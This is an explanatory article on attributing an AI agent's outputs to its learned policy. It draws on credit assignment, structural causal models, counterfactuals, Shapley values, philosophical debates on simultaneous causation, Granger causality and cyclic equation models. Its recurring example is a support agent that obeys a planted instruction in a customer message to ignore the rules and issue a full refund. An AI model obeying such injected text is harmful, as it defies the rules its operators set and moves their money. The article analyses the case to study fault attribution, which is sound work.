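# Attributing an AI agent's outputs to its policy when the agent and its surroundings influence each other

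## What does it mean to credit an output to a policy?

Attribution means working out what produced an AI agent's output and how much of the later result the agent accounts for. Most of the tools for this come from reinforcement learning and causal inference. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The field has studied a version of the attribution problem, called credit assignment, since Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. When a strategy succeeds, the learner has to divide the credit among the many decisions that went into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized causal inference mathematically from the 1990s onward.

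*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a run of a customer-support agent built on a large language model. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the tool that issues the refund, and writes a polite confirmation. The message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and refund in full, and the agent should not have issued the refund. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that called the refund tool just because the money left there, since the call followed mechanically from a decision one step earlier.

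Three questions about the run are easy to confuse. The first is what made the agent produce this output, and the planted instruction is an obvious candidate. The second is what the output caused. The tool call moved the money, not the confirmation that came after it. The third is how much of the result is due to the agent's learned policy rather than the prompt, the tools or luck. These questions can have different answers. The planted instruction may explain why the agent chose a refund, but a different model might have read the same instruction and refused, in which case the policy is partly to blame.

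### The policy and what surrounds it

A policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the weights fix that rule. An output, or action, is what the agent emits at one step, such as a text, a tool call or a motor command. The environment is everything outside the policy that its actions can affect and that supplies its observations. In the refund run, it includes the customer, the order database and the refund tool. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent acts, the action changes the state of the environment, and the agent may then observe part of the new state and receive a reward. Because each action alters the policy's later inputs, the policy and environment form a feedback loop, or closed loop.

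The record of a run is its trajectory. In compact form, Shah's version of it is

$$\tau = \bigl(s_0,\; \{(a_k, o_k)\}_{k=1}^{n},\; y\bigr),$$

where $s_0$ is what the agent starts from, $a_k$ is the action it draws from its policy at step $k$, $o_k$ is the tool's reply, and $y$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome.

The harness, or scaffold, is the software that assembles the text a language model reads and carries out the tool calls the model proposes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, distinguish the model's proposal from the executed action, because the harness may block, retry or translate the proposal. A customer sees one agent, but for anyone crediting the learned policy, the harness is part of the environment. It can affect results considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9%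 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, with a standardized harness and 55.4% with another harness, Claude Code.

The natural remedy is to hold either the model or the harness fixed and change the other. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores from both kinds of comparison. With the model fixed at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With the harness fixed, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. These differences don't show that a harness contributes a constant number of points, because the contribution of each part depends on the other. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that for open-weight models, the choice of harness affected cost more than accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tested four harnesses with each of several models, the ranking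 of the harnesses changed from model to model.

### A run as a set of equations

A structural causal model makes such claims precise. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, the model has four ingredients: the variables to explain, the noise variables that come from outside, a function for each explained variable that sets its value from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, write an agent's run in this form with two equations per step:

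$$A_t = g_A(S_t, Z_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = g_S(S_t, A_t, U_t).$$

The action $A_t$ is a function of the state $S_t$ and the policy noise $Z_t$. The next state is a function of the current state, the action and the environment noise $U_t$. For the support agent, $Z_t$ is the random draw the model uses to pick its words, and $U_t$ covers things like a tool timing out or a customer being in a bad mood. Once all the noise values are fixed, the whole run is determined.

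*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) includes a small test in which the agent's first action selects one of two branches. On one branch, the agent's last action determines whether it earns the reward. On the other, a fair coin flip determines this, regardless of the agent's last action. If the agent takes the coin branch and earns the reward, its last action came just before the reward but contributed nothing to it.

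### Seeing, doing and imagining

A causal model lets one ask three kinds of question, and Bareinboim and colleagues use a medical example to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. High blood pressure occurs in 95% of the resistant patients and in none of the others. Physicians prescribe a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others.

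In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. If everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. The drug therefore does harm on average. It is associated with survival in the records because resistance is a confounder, a common cause that affects both survival and, through blood pressure, the prescription.

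A counterfactual describes what would have happened in the same case, with the same noise, if one thing had been different. In the model, about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it. That is far below the 25% for the whole population, because hardly any of those who died untreated were resistant. No trial can measure this figure, since nobody can bring these patients back and treat them. One has to compute it from the model by keeping the noise values that fit what happened, replacing the prescription, and solving the equations again.

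The physicians' prescribing rule plays the same role in this example as a policy does in an agent's run. If a support agent gives refunds mostly to angry customers, refunds will be correlated with lost customers in its logs, regardless of how refunds affect loyalty.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which are typically about the future, from counterfactual questions, which are typically about events that have already occurred. "Did this refund cause this loss?" is a counterfactual question. To answer such questions, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez infer the environment noise from the observed step and then reuse it with another action. Suppose the next state is the current state plus the action plus the noise. If action 1 led from state 2 to state 5, the noise was 2, so action 0 would have led to state 4.

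This approach requires knowing the equation. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) points out that transition probabilities, the chances of each next state given the present state and action, are enough for prediction but not for counterfactuals. Suppose half of all customers complain after a refund, and half complain after a refusal. It could be that half of customers always complain and the rest never do, or that half complain only after refunds and the other half only after refusals. Both explanations give the same probabilities. But if a customer complained after a refund, a refusal would certainly have led to a complaint under the first explanation and certainly not under the second. Logs from ordinary runs cannot show which explanation is right, however many there are.

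Analysts get past this by making assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that the noise is independent across state-action pairs, so they draw fresh noise once the imagined run departs from the real one. For the complaining customer, that gives a probability of one half. They defend the assumption by arguing that any decision process can be represented this way with the same optimal policy. That is a good reason to use it in training, but it isn't evidence about the actual customer. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) acknowledges that analysts rarely know the true causal model.

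### Compared with what?

Saying that an action contributed something means comparing it with an alternative, called the baseline, which can be another action, another input, or another policy. Pignatelli and colleagues found wide agreement on the informal idea of credit but none on its mathematics. They treat credit in general as a function of a context, an action and a goal, and they require the context to include some account of how the agent would behave otherwise.

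Suppose the support agent's policy issues a refund 90% of the time at the point of decision. An earlier version of the model did so 10% of the time, and a random choice among the four available actions would do so 25% of the time. The outcome scores 1 if the money wrongly leaves and 0 if it stays, and only a refund at this point sends it out. In the recorded run the agent issued the refund, so the score is 1.

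| Baseline | Expected score under the baseline | Contribution of the decision to refund |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four actions | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Earlier version of the policy | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Same policy, sampled again | 0.90 | 0.10 |

All three figures are correct answers to different questions. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the comparison with the same policy. They call it the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ minus the expected return when the policy chooses the action. If a policy always issued a refund, this comparison would give the refund a contribution of exactly zero, even though the policy's habit of refunding is the entire fault. Shah's basic operation has the same limitation, because it redraws one action from the unchanged policy and lets the agent continue (a form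 of replay). It can find a step at which another draw would have prevented the failure, but finding a fault in what the policy always does requires substituting another policy, which Shah's system also allows.

Li and colleagues show how the choice of baseline changes the credit each step gets in the same run of DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The run takes 13 steps, all of them necessary. When the baseline is a policy that acts at random, the credit spreads almost evenly over the steps and tapers off once the door is open, because a random policy sometimes reaches the goal from there. The second baseline is a policy that walks the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. Against this baseline, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key, opening the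 door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have missed share the credit equally.

### Sharing credit among several actions

Comparing one action at a time can assign too much blame when actions work together. Suppose the bad refund required two lapses by the agent, which overlooked that the return period had expired and later skipped a manager's approval. If the agent had avoided either lapse, the refund would not have gone out. The one-at-a-time method therefore blames each lapse for the full refund, and the total blame comes to twice the amount refunded.

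The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total effect by averaging what each contributor adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. Let $f(C)$ be the change in the outcome when baseline actions replace the set $C$ of the run's $T$ actions, with the noise handled as before. The share of action $t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{C \not\ni t} \frac{|C|!\,(T-|C|-1)!}{T!}\,\bigl[f(C \cup \{t\}) - f(C)\bigr].$$

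The bracket is what replacing action $t$ adds once the actions in $C$ have been replaced with baseline actions, and the fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the actions in $C$ come before $t$. With a baseline that never lapses, replacing either lapse alone changes the outcome by 1, and so does replacing both. Whichever lapse is replaced first therefore adds 1, and the other adds 0. Each lapse comes first in half the orders, so each gets a share of ½.

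The two shares sum to 1, the size of the actual effect. Shares always add up to the difference between the outcome of the run and the outcome if the baseline had chosen every action, a property called efficiency. An action that never changes the outcome, whichever other actions it is combined with, gets a share of zero. These properties are desirable, but they only concern how the effect is divided. A badly chosen baseline or a wrong guess about the noise still affects every share.

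### The action as effect and as cause

In the drug example the causes ran one way, from resistance through blood pressure and prescription to survival. In an agent's run, states and actions influence each other. The order record is in the support agent's context because the agent looked it up, so if we credit the refund to that record, part of the credit belongs to the policy. In the equations, $S_t$ helps to set $A_t$, which helps to set $S_{t+1}$, which helps to set $A_{t+1}$. A log in which states and actions vary together is compatible with influence in both directions.

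The time subscripts order the equations so that every variable depends only on earlier ones. Bareinboim and colleagues assume such an order throughout, so no function in their models can take a later variable as an input. But a log may be too coarse to supply the subscripts. If it has one entry per minute, and the agent and customer exchanged a dozen messages in that minute, then the state and the action depend on each other within a single entry. The analyst must then solve the two equations together, and the order of the entries no longer shows which variable changed first.

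## Must a cause come before its effect?

A coarse log may not show whether a support agent's refund offer or a customer's anger came first. How much this matters depends on whether a cause comes before its effect by definition. If so, the log is missing some of the causal facts. If causation instead means that intervening to change one thing would change another, the order is only a clue to the direction of influence, and other evidence could take its place.

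### Time order as a requirement

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that causes come before their effects. He thought a causal law says that events of one type follow events of another. Huemer and Kovitz (2003), in *Causation as Simultaneous and Continuous*, trace this view to two of his other beliefs. He believed that nothing can act at a time when it does not exist, so a cause must be right next to its effect in time. He also believed that time consists of indivisible moments, each with a next one. Hume also argued against simultaneous causes, on the grounds that if each event in a causal chain happened at the same moment as the event it caused, the whole chain would happen in a single moment.

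Reisach, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, apply the requirement to causal graphs, which have an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Most methods for such graphs assume the graphs are acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. In their example, aspirin relieves headaches, but headaches also lead people to take aspirin. Morning aspirin can affect an afternoon headache, and a morning headache can affect whether someone takes aspirin in the afternoon. If the graph has only one variable for aspirin and one for headaches, whatever the time of day, the two arrows form a cycle.

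They therefore treat each variable as a summary, such as a sum, of measurements made at particular times. Writing $X_s$ for a measurement of one quantity at time $s$ and $Y_t$ for a measurement of another at time $t$, their condition is

$$X_s \leadsto Y_t \;\Longrightarrow\; s < t,$$

where the wavy arrow stands for any causal path, direct or indirect. If every measurement of X comes before every measurement of Y, then Y cannot affect X, and one can check this just by looking at how the measurements were made. If the measurements alternate, the graph is acyclic only when one of the influences happens to be missing, and establishing that takes causal knowledge. An agent's run alternates in this way, since actions and observations take turns. Treating all the actions as one variable and all the observations as another produces a cycle.

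Unrolling removes the cycle by giving each variable a separate copy for each point in time. Reisach and colleagues warn that this requires measurements at a finer resolution, and that the new variables may suit the original question less well. They expect unrolling to be difficult for quantities that interact at high frequency, such as stock prices.

They also show how combining events from different times can produce a causal arrow that points backward. Suppose aspirin at time 0 cures a headache at time 0.2, and an unrelated headache at time 0.8 keeps the person home from work at time 1. An analyst adds the two headaches into one score. Aspirin and absence each correlate with the score but not with each other, as two independent causes of a common effect would. A standard algorithm for finding causal graphs would draw an arrow from the absence to the headache score, although the absence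 came last.

This is a good reason to record times. It is weaker evidence that causes must come first, because Reisach and colleagues assume the strict inequality without arguing for it. They quote Pearl's complaint that relying on time rules out in advance any case where the order is not well defined, and they respond that real measurements always happen at some time. But two measurements can happen at the same time, and then the inequality implies that neither quantity affected the other.

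### Causes that act at the same moment

Huemer and Kovitz think that in a great many cases a cause and its effect happen at the same time. A lead ball resting on a cushion causes a dent, and the dent is there while the ball presses down. As one end of a seesaw goes down, the other goes up. A caboose moves as the train engine pulls it.

The usual reply is that there is a small delay. The coupling between the engine and the caboose stretches a little before the caboose moves, and under special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light. Each stage of the engine's motion would then cause a slightly later stage of the caboose's motion. Huemer and Kovitz answer with classical physics. Newton's second law, $F = ma$, relates a body's acceleration to the force acting on it at the same time. When two balls collide, they deform gradually, and their accelerations rise and fall with the force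 between them. The force on a charged particle depends on the electric and magnetic fields at its own location at that moment. The delay along the train can build up over many local interactions even if none of them involves a delay.

They respond that Hume's argument about chains only works if each moment has a next one. In continuous time, there is always another moment between any two. A force that acts over an interval changes a body's velocity over that same interval, so a process can last without being a string of separate events.

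They then use Hume's principle to argue against him. If a cause and its direct effect each occupy a different point in time, there is a gap between them, and the cause acts when it no longer exists. If instead they are stretches of time, one right after the other, the cause either directly affects the second half of the effect or it doesn't. If it does, it acts across a gap. If it doesn't, it directly caused at most the first half, and the same argument applies to that half. So if time is continuous and nothing acts across a gap in time, a cause cannot come before its direct effect, though it can still come before its indirect effects.

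The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin objected that producing an effect alters its cause. When the ball presses on the cushion with a certain force, the cushion compresses and pushes back harder, so the ball presses harder too. If all this happened at once, the ball would be exerting two different forces at the same moment. Huemer and Kovitz reply that the force changes continuously and has each value only for an instant, which is too short to compress anything. The cause is the varying force over an interval, and the compression happens over the same interval.

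A robot hand squeezing a sponge is a case of this kind. A language model agent is different because it reads a fixed text and then produces an output. Its steps come one after another, much like Hume's moments, so the argument from continuous time is no reason to treat its input and output as simultaneous.

If causes and effects can be simultaneous, something other than time has to distinguish them. Huemer and Kovitz point out that the arrangement of a physical system determines how each body accelerates, but different arrangements can produce the same acceleration. For example, a body falling near the Earth's surface and a body in a car speeding up can both accelerate at 9.8 meters per second per second. The arrangement can therefore be a sufficient cause of the acceleration, but not the other way around. This test would not distinguish cause from effect when two quantities each determine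 the other.

### Dependence without a clock

Interventionists hold that X causes Y if setting X differently, while holding the other causes of Y fixed, would change Y. This definition doesn't require a cause to come before its effect. Time order is still good evidence of which is the cause, because nobody has found a way to change the past.

Weinberger's *Reintroducing Dynamics into Static Causal Models* explains how the economist Herbert Simon found a causal direction in equations that do not mention time. The gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and one can solve it for any of them. In a sealed container, the walls fix the volume and a heat bath fixes the temperature. One has to know those two values before solving for the pressure, so the pressure is the effect. If the container has a movable piston and the experimenter fixes the pressure instead, the same law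 makes the volume the effect. The method requires some causal knowledge at the start, because someone has to specify which quantities the setup fixes from outside.

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, define causes in terms of decisions. They begin with the state of the world, which together with a decision settles every outcome. It plays much the same role as the noise values in a structural causal model. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it would have the same value whatever the decision was. They also need a limited version of this idea. Let $X(S,d)$ be the value of X in state $S$ under decision $d$. Then X is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by Y if, for every possible state and every two options $d$ and $d'$,

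$$X(S,d)\neq X(S,d')\;\Longrightarrow\;Y(S,d)\neq Y(S,d').$$

In other words, the decision affects X only when it affects Y. The causes of X are a set of variables for which this holds, and for which it would stop holding if any member were removed. Suppose a physician's recommendation of a treatment affects a patient's recovery only if it affects whether the patient takes the treatment. Taking the treatment is then a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. The definition doesn't refer to time.

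One variable can be responsive to another without being correlated with it. If someone bets on a fair coin toss, winning is responsive to the bet, because the other bet would have had the opposite result on the same toss. But the chance of winning is one half for either bet. The same could be true of refunds and complaints in the earlier example, where half of the customers complain either way.

Causes in this sense are relative to a set of decisions. Heckerman and Shachter note that a patient's genes are a cause only if one considers a decision that would change them, even an imaginary one. Likewise, an analyst who considers changing only an agent's prompts will never find its weights among the causes of its outputs.

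The definition can also make two variables causes of each other. In the betting example, the bettor wins exactly when the coin matches the bet, so matching and winning are each a cause of the other. Heckerman and Shachter observe that any uncertainty removes this symmetry. If the person tossing the coin might cheat, so that the bettor could match and still lose, matching causes winning but not vice versa.

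### The objection from laws at a moment

Jäger, in *Counterfactual Dependence Is Not Sufficient for Causation*, argues that one event can depend on another without the other causing it. His examples involve synchronic laws, which relate separate events at the same moment. In the simplest example, a law makes the two halves of a world always mirror each other. When a person in one half claps, their mirror image in the other half claps too, and would not have clapped if the person had not. But earlier events in the image's own half fully explain its clap, so the person's clap did not cause it.

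Some people find this world too artificial to prove anything, so Jäger also gives an example from standard physics. By Gauss's law, the electric flux through a closed surface, the net amount of electric field pointing outward, is proportional to the charge inside. The example is a single proton at rest in an otherwise empty universe. If the proton were absent at a certain moment, there would be no charge afterward, because charge is conserved, and the flux through any sphere around that place would be zero. If the sphere is large enough, light leaving the proton at that moment cannot reach it before someone measures the flux. The flux still depends on whether the proton was there, even though no influence had time to travel from the proton to the sphere.

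The example is also a problem for the view that one event causes another if the second depends on the first and comes later. Suppose an instrument at the sphere writes its reading on a piece of paper, and the paper lies there until light from the proton could have reached it. The writing on the paper at that point depends on the proton's earlier presence, but it only records a measurement that the proton's presence could not have influenced.

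Jäger considers requiring that the dependence run in only one direction, but the paper is a counterexample to this proposal too. If the paper had said something else, the natural explanation would be smeared ink, not a proton missing a week earlier. He also proves that several well-known definitions of causation based on structural equations have the same problem, because they treat each equation as a set of statements about what would happen if the variables had other values.

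An interventionist can reply that one must be able to set each variable separately. On Weinberger's account, an intervention on a cause may influence the effect only through that cause. Jäger himself points out that removing the proton while keeping Gauss's law would mean changing the electric field at every distance at once. The flux at the sphere would change because someone changed the field there, so this isn't an intervention on the proton alone. Similarly, nobody in the mirror world can stop one clap without stopping the other.

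This reply has two problems. First, it leaves the theory unable to describe how the proton and the flux are related at a moment, and Jäger thinks particle positions and electric fluxes are just the sort of thing a theory of causation should cover. Second, it uses a causal notion, influence "only through that cause," to explain what an intervention is. That is a serious problem for philosophers who hope to define causation in noncausal terms, but an analyst studying an agent doesn't need such a definition. Weinberger notes that one common approach to causal graphs leaves "direct cause" undefined. Jäger concludes that dependence is plausibly causal when it comes from laws about how a system evolves over time, but he leaves open how to separate this dependence from other kinds.

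Most variables in an agent's run are easy to set separately. A tester can replace a tool's reply without changing the agent's previous action, or force an action without changing the customer's previous message. But some pairs of variables can't be set separately. If an agent is working through 100 tickets, the number closed and the number still open always add up to 100, and neither causes the other. Two copies of one policy are more like the mirror world, since changing their shared weights changes both.

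### Why many causal models carry no time index

Many causal graphs leave out time, even though it matters so much in practice. Weinberger attributes this to the framework's history, since part of it came from an econometric tradition that used simultaneous equations to describe long-run relationships between quantities that had settled. Anyone who uses a graph without time indices therefore assumes that the system is observed over a long enough period for causes to have had their full effects.

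Suppose that changing X moves Y to one value after a second and to another after two seconds, where it stays. If an arrow from X to Y has no times attached, it is unclear which value of Y to use. Weinberger proposes using the second. On his reading, the two variables are observed at the same time, when X is still at its new value and Y has stopped changing. Unlike Huemer and Kovitz, he doesn't need causes to be truly simultaneous with their effects, because X affected Y before the two were observed.

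Weinberger's bathtub example, which he takes from Simon and Yumi Iwasaki, shows that the right causal graph can depend on the timescale. Water runs in at a fixed rate and out through a drain. Deeper water puts more pressure on the bottom, which pushes more water out. A bigger drain increases the outflow at first, but the water level then drops until the outflow equals the inflow again. In the long run, the size of the drain affects the depth but not the outflow. The arrows between depth, pressure and outflow also point the opposite way in the long-run graph, which Weinberger admits is far from intuitive. A log of an agent's daily averages and a log of its individual steps could similarly support different graphs, even if both logs are accurate.

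### Inferring causes from time order

Analysts who have time series but cannot intervene often use the order of events as evidence. The best-known method comes from the economist Clive Granger, who published it in 1969. X is said to Granger-cause Y if the past values of X help to predict Y, over and above what the past values of Y already tell us. In the usual linear form, with $p$ past values of each variable, the equation is

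$$Y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\,Y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\,X_{t-i} + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the prediction error. If at least one of the $b_i$ differs from zero, X Granger-causes Y. In practice, one fits the equation with and without the X terms and tests whether including them reduces the errors by more than chance would. For a support agent, one might ask whether the number of refunds in the last hour helps to predict complaints in this hour, given the number of complaints in the last hour. One can run the test in both directions, and a feedback loop can give a positive result in each.

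The test is about prediction, so it can go wrong whenever prediction and influence come apart. One way is for the log to be slower than the loop. Imagine an agent that adjusts the number of servers to the length of a queue. Let $A_t$ be the number of servers in second $t$ and $S_t$ the length of the queue, both measured as differences from their usual levels, and suppose that

$$A_t = 0.8\,S_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad S_t = -0.8\,A_{t-1} + \eta_t,$$

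where $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are independent noise. When the queue is long, the agent adds servers a second later, and a second after that the extra servers shorten the queue.

If the log only has every second entry, the analyst sees the result of substituting one equation into the other:

$$A_t = -0.64\,A_{t-2} + 0.8\,\eta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The queue no longer appears in the equation for the servers, and the same substitution removes the servers from the equation for the queue. Each series now depends only on its own past, so a Granger test would find no influence in either direction, however long the log was.

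If the log has only every third entry, one more substitution gives a coefficient of $-0.64 \times 0.8 = -0.512$ on the length of the queue three seconds earlier. The test now detects an influence, but with the wrong sign. An analyst might conclude that the agent removes servers when the queue gets longer, when it actually adds them, and report a serious fault in the policy.

Weinberger gives another example, from the economist Kevin Hoover. A drunk man wanders at random after leaving a bar, and a worried friend follows at a distance, catching up whenever the gap gets too wide. Someone who observes them on too long a timescale sees that they stay together but not who is following whom. On too short a timescale, it is hard to notice that they stay together. So more frequent records are not enough if they cover only a short period.

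Forecasts cause a different problem. Suppose an agent that manages a shop's stock reads the weather forecast on Monday and orders umbrellas, and on Tuesday it rains. If the data include orders and rainfall but not forecasts, the orders will help predict the next day's rain, so ordering umbrellas will pass the test for Granger-causing rain. Adding the forecast to the equation would fix this if the orders contained no further information about the weather. But an agent may compute its own forecast without recording it.

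The forecast the agent had on Monday caused it to order umbrellas. People might well say that it ordered them because it was going to rain, which makes the cause sound later than the effect. Earlier weather conditions led to both the forecast and the rain. The example is therefore consistent with the principle that causes come first, and it shows that an earlier event can predict a later one without causing it. It would rain even if someone blocked the order, so in Heckerman and Shachter's terms the rain is unresponsive to the order.

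Suppose an agent predicts that a bank will fail and withdraws its client's money, and the bank fails the next day. If the withdrawal was large enough, it may have helped cause the failure. As in the umbrella case, the log contains a forecast, then an action, then the predicted event. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the action, which cannot be determined from the order of events.

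### Where the order is in doubt for an agent

A policy comes before its outputs. If the weights are fixed during a run, they exist before every output in it, and the model uses them to compute each one. When developers retrain a model on the results of its own outputs, those outputs influence the next version of the weights, but each version still comes before the outputs it produces. In both cases the policy meets Hume's condition that a cause must come before its effect, but this does not determine how much of an output to credit to the policy.

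The order within a single call to a language model is also clear. The model cannot respond to a tool's reply that arrived after the call began, because the reply wasn't in its input. A harness that saves the exact text of every call therefore records what the model was given before each output, even if the timestamps are missing or wrong.

It can be unclear whether an agent's action came before or after an event in its surroundings. A customer may send a second message while the refund is going through, or another program may change the order database while the agent is composing its answer. If the log is coarse, or combines entries from machines whose clocks disagree, the entries may not be in the order the events happened. The saved texts can settle part of this, because they show which of the customer's messages the agent had read before it offered the refund. They don't show whether the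 customer had seen the offer before writing the next angry message.

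## How can processes that influence each other at once be given a causal model?

An analyst can model the loop between discounts and angry messages without knowing which came first. One way is to unroll the loop over the rounds of the conversation, so that a discount in one round affects the customer's annoyance in the next. The other is to write one equation for the discount and one for the annoyance, each including the other variable, and solve them together. Economists call these simultaneous equations.

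Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, trace structural causal models to several fields, including genetics (Sewall Wright, 1921) and econometrics (Trygve Haavelmo, 1943). The standard economic example of a loop is a market, where the price of a product depends on how much people supply and demand, and those amounts depend on the price.

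*Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables*, by Poole and Crowley, quotes the economist Robert Strotz, who argued in 1960 that simultaneous equations get any causal meaning they have from a system without loops. The equations either approximate that system or describe its equilibrium, the values it settles on.

### A loop solved all at once

Suppose a support agent offers larger discounts to more annoyed customers, and larger discounts make customers less annoyed. Let $a$ be the discount and $s$ the customer's annoyance, both measured as differences from their usual levels. In each conversation, they settle on values that satisfy

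$$a = 0.5\,s + u, \qquad s = -0.8\,a + v.$$

The policy's response to annoyance is 0.5, and the customer's response to a discount is −0.8. The noise variable $u$ covers other reasons for the agent to be generous, such as which version of the prompt the conversation used. The noise variable $v$ covers other sources of annoyance, such as a late parcel. Both stay constant during a conversation and vary independently between conversations, with variance 1. The log records the discount and the annoyance once per conversation, after they have settled.

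Substituting the second equation into the first gives $1.4\,a = u + 0.5\,v$, so the solution is

$$a = \frac{u + 0.5\,v}{1.4}, \qquad s = \frac{v - 0.8\,u}{1.4}.$$

An analyst who wants to know how the policy responds to annoyance might regress $a$ on $s$, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts the discount from the annoyance. The slope of this line is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)} = \frac{0.5 - 0.8}{1 + 0.64} \approx -0.18.$$

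This estimate has the wrong sign. It implies that the agent gives smaller discounts to angrier customers, when it actually gives them larger ones. When the prompt makes the agent generous, the customer calms down, so the log contains many conversations with a large discount and little annoyance. A longer log would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

The slope is a weighted average of the policy's response, 0.5, and the reciprocal of the customer's response, 1/(−0.8) = −1.25, with weights that depend on the noise. If late parcels became more common and raised the variance of $v$ from 1 to 4, the slope would be about +0.26, even though neither the policy nor the customers had changed how they respond.

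### Recovering the policy's response

The intervention do(s = 1) replaces the second equation and leaves the first unchanged, so $a = 0.5 + u$, which averages 0.5. A tester could make this intervention by replacing the customer with a script that expresses the same level of annoyance whatever the discount.

If nobody can script the customer, an instrument may be enough to estimate the policy's response. An instrument is a recorded variable that changes $s$, affects $a$ only through $s$, and is independent of the other influences on $a$. Suppose the log records how late each parcel was, and each day of delay adds 1 to $v$. In the solution above, a day's delay raises the annoyance by 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and the discount by 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. Dividing the rise in the discount by the rise in annoyance gives 0.5, the policy's true response. The analyst doesn't need to know $u$, because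 it is independent of the delay.

This fails if the nudge also affects the agent by another route. Suppose the agent looks up the delivery record and adds 0.2 to the discount for each day of delay, whatever the customer's mood. A day's delay then raises the discount by 0.5 and the annoyance by 0.6, so the estimate is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. An analyst who mistakenly used the prompt version as the instrument would get −1.25, because the prompt version acts on the agent and not the customer.

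The data may not reveal such a mistake. Spirtes (1995), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, considers a linear loop between two variables with a separate outside influence on each. He reports Thomas Richardson's observation that exchanging the targets of the two outside influences gives a graph that implies exactly the same independences. The discount example shows why. Solving the first equation for $s$ and the second for $a$ gives

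$$a = -1.25\,s + 1.25\,v, \qquad s = 2\,a - 2\,u.$$

These equations are algebraically equivalent to the originals, but as a causal model they describe an agent that gives smaller discounts to angrier customers, and customers who get angrier when they receive discounts. The late parcel now directly affects the agent, and the prompt version directly affects the customer. Both models fit every logged conversation equally well, so choosing between them requires knowing how the system works, such as whether the agent could see the delivery record.

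With the right equations, the analyst can answer counterfactual questions about a single conversation. Suppose the discount settled at 0.5 and the annoyance at 0.6. The noise values must then have been $u = 0.2$ and $v = 1$. If the agent had kept the discount at zero throughout, the annoyance would have been 1, so the discount lowered it by 0.4.

### The same loop in rounds

To unroll the loop, let the customer react to the previous discount and the agent to the current annoyance:

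$$s_t = -0.8\,a_{t-1} + v, \qquad a_t = 0.5\,s_t + u.$$

Suppose the parcel is late, so $v = 1$, while $u = 0$ and there is no discount at the start. The annoyance begins at 1, and the agent offers 0.5. The annoyance falls to 0.6, so the agent reduces its offer to 0.3, and the annoyance rises to 0.76. The next values are 0.70 and 0.72, and the annoyance converges to 1/1.4, or about 0.714, which is the solution of the simultaneous equations. Each round multiplies the distance from this final value by −0.4, the product of the two responses.

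No variable in the unrolled model affects its own past, so Spirtes treats a graph with a loop as a compact way to draw its unrolled version, an infinite graph without loops. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) prove for linear systems that, under three conditions, the compact model's simultaneous equations give the same distribution as running the rounds forever, with or without an intervention. The noise must stay constant over time. Each update must be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two possible states closer together. Anyone who intervenes on a variable must hold it at the chosen value at every step. The discount example satisfies these conditions if both sides react to the previous round.

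The numbers in the two models can still differ. Suppose annoyance lingers, so that

$$s_t = 0.5\,s_{t-1} - 0.4\,a_{t-1} + 0.5\,v.$$

A discount now lowers the annoyance by only 0.4 in the next round. If the discount stays in place, the effect builds up until the annoyance settles at $-0.8\,a + v$, as before. An analyst with a log of every message could correctly report a response of −0.4, while another with one entry per conversation could correctly report −0.8.

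A loop may also never settle. If the policy's response were 1.5 instead of 0.5, each round would multiply the distance from the equilibrium by −1.2. The annoyance would go 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59, and so on, in growing swings. The simultaneous equations would still have exactly one solution, with an annoyance of about 0.45, so an analyst who only solved them would not learn that the conversation never reaches it.

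### Loops that run continuously

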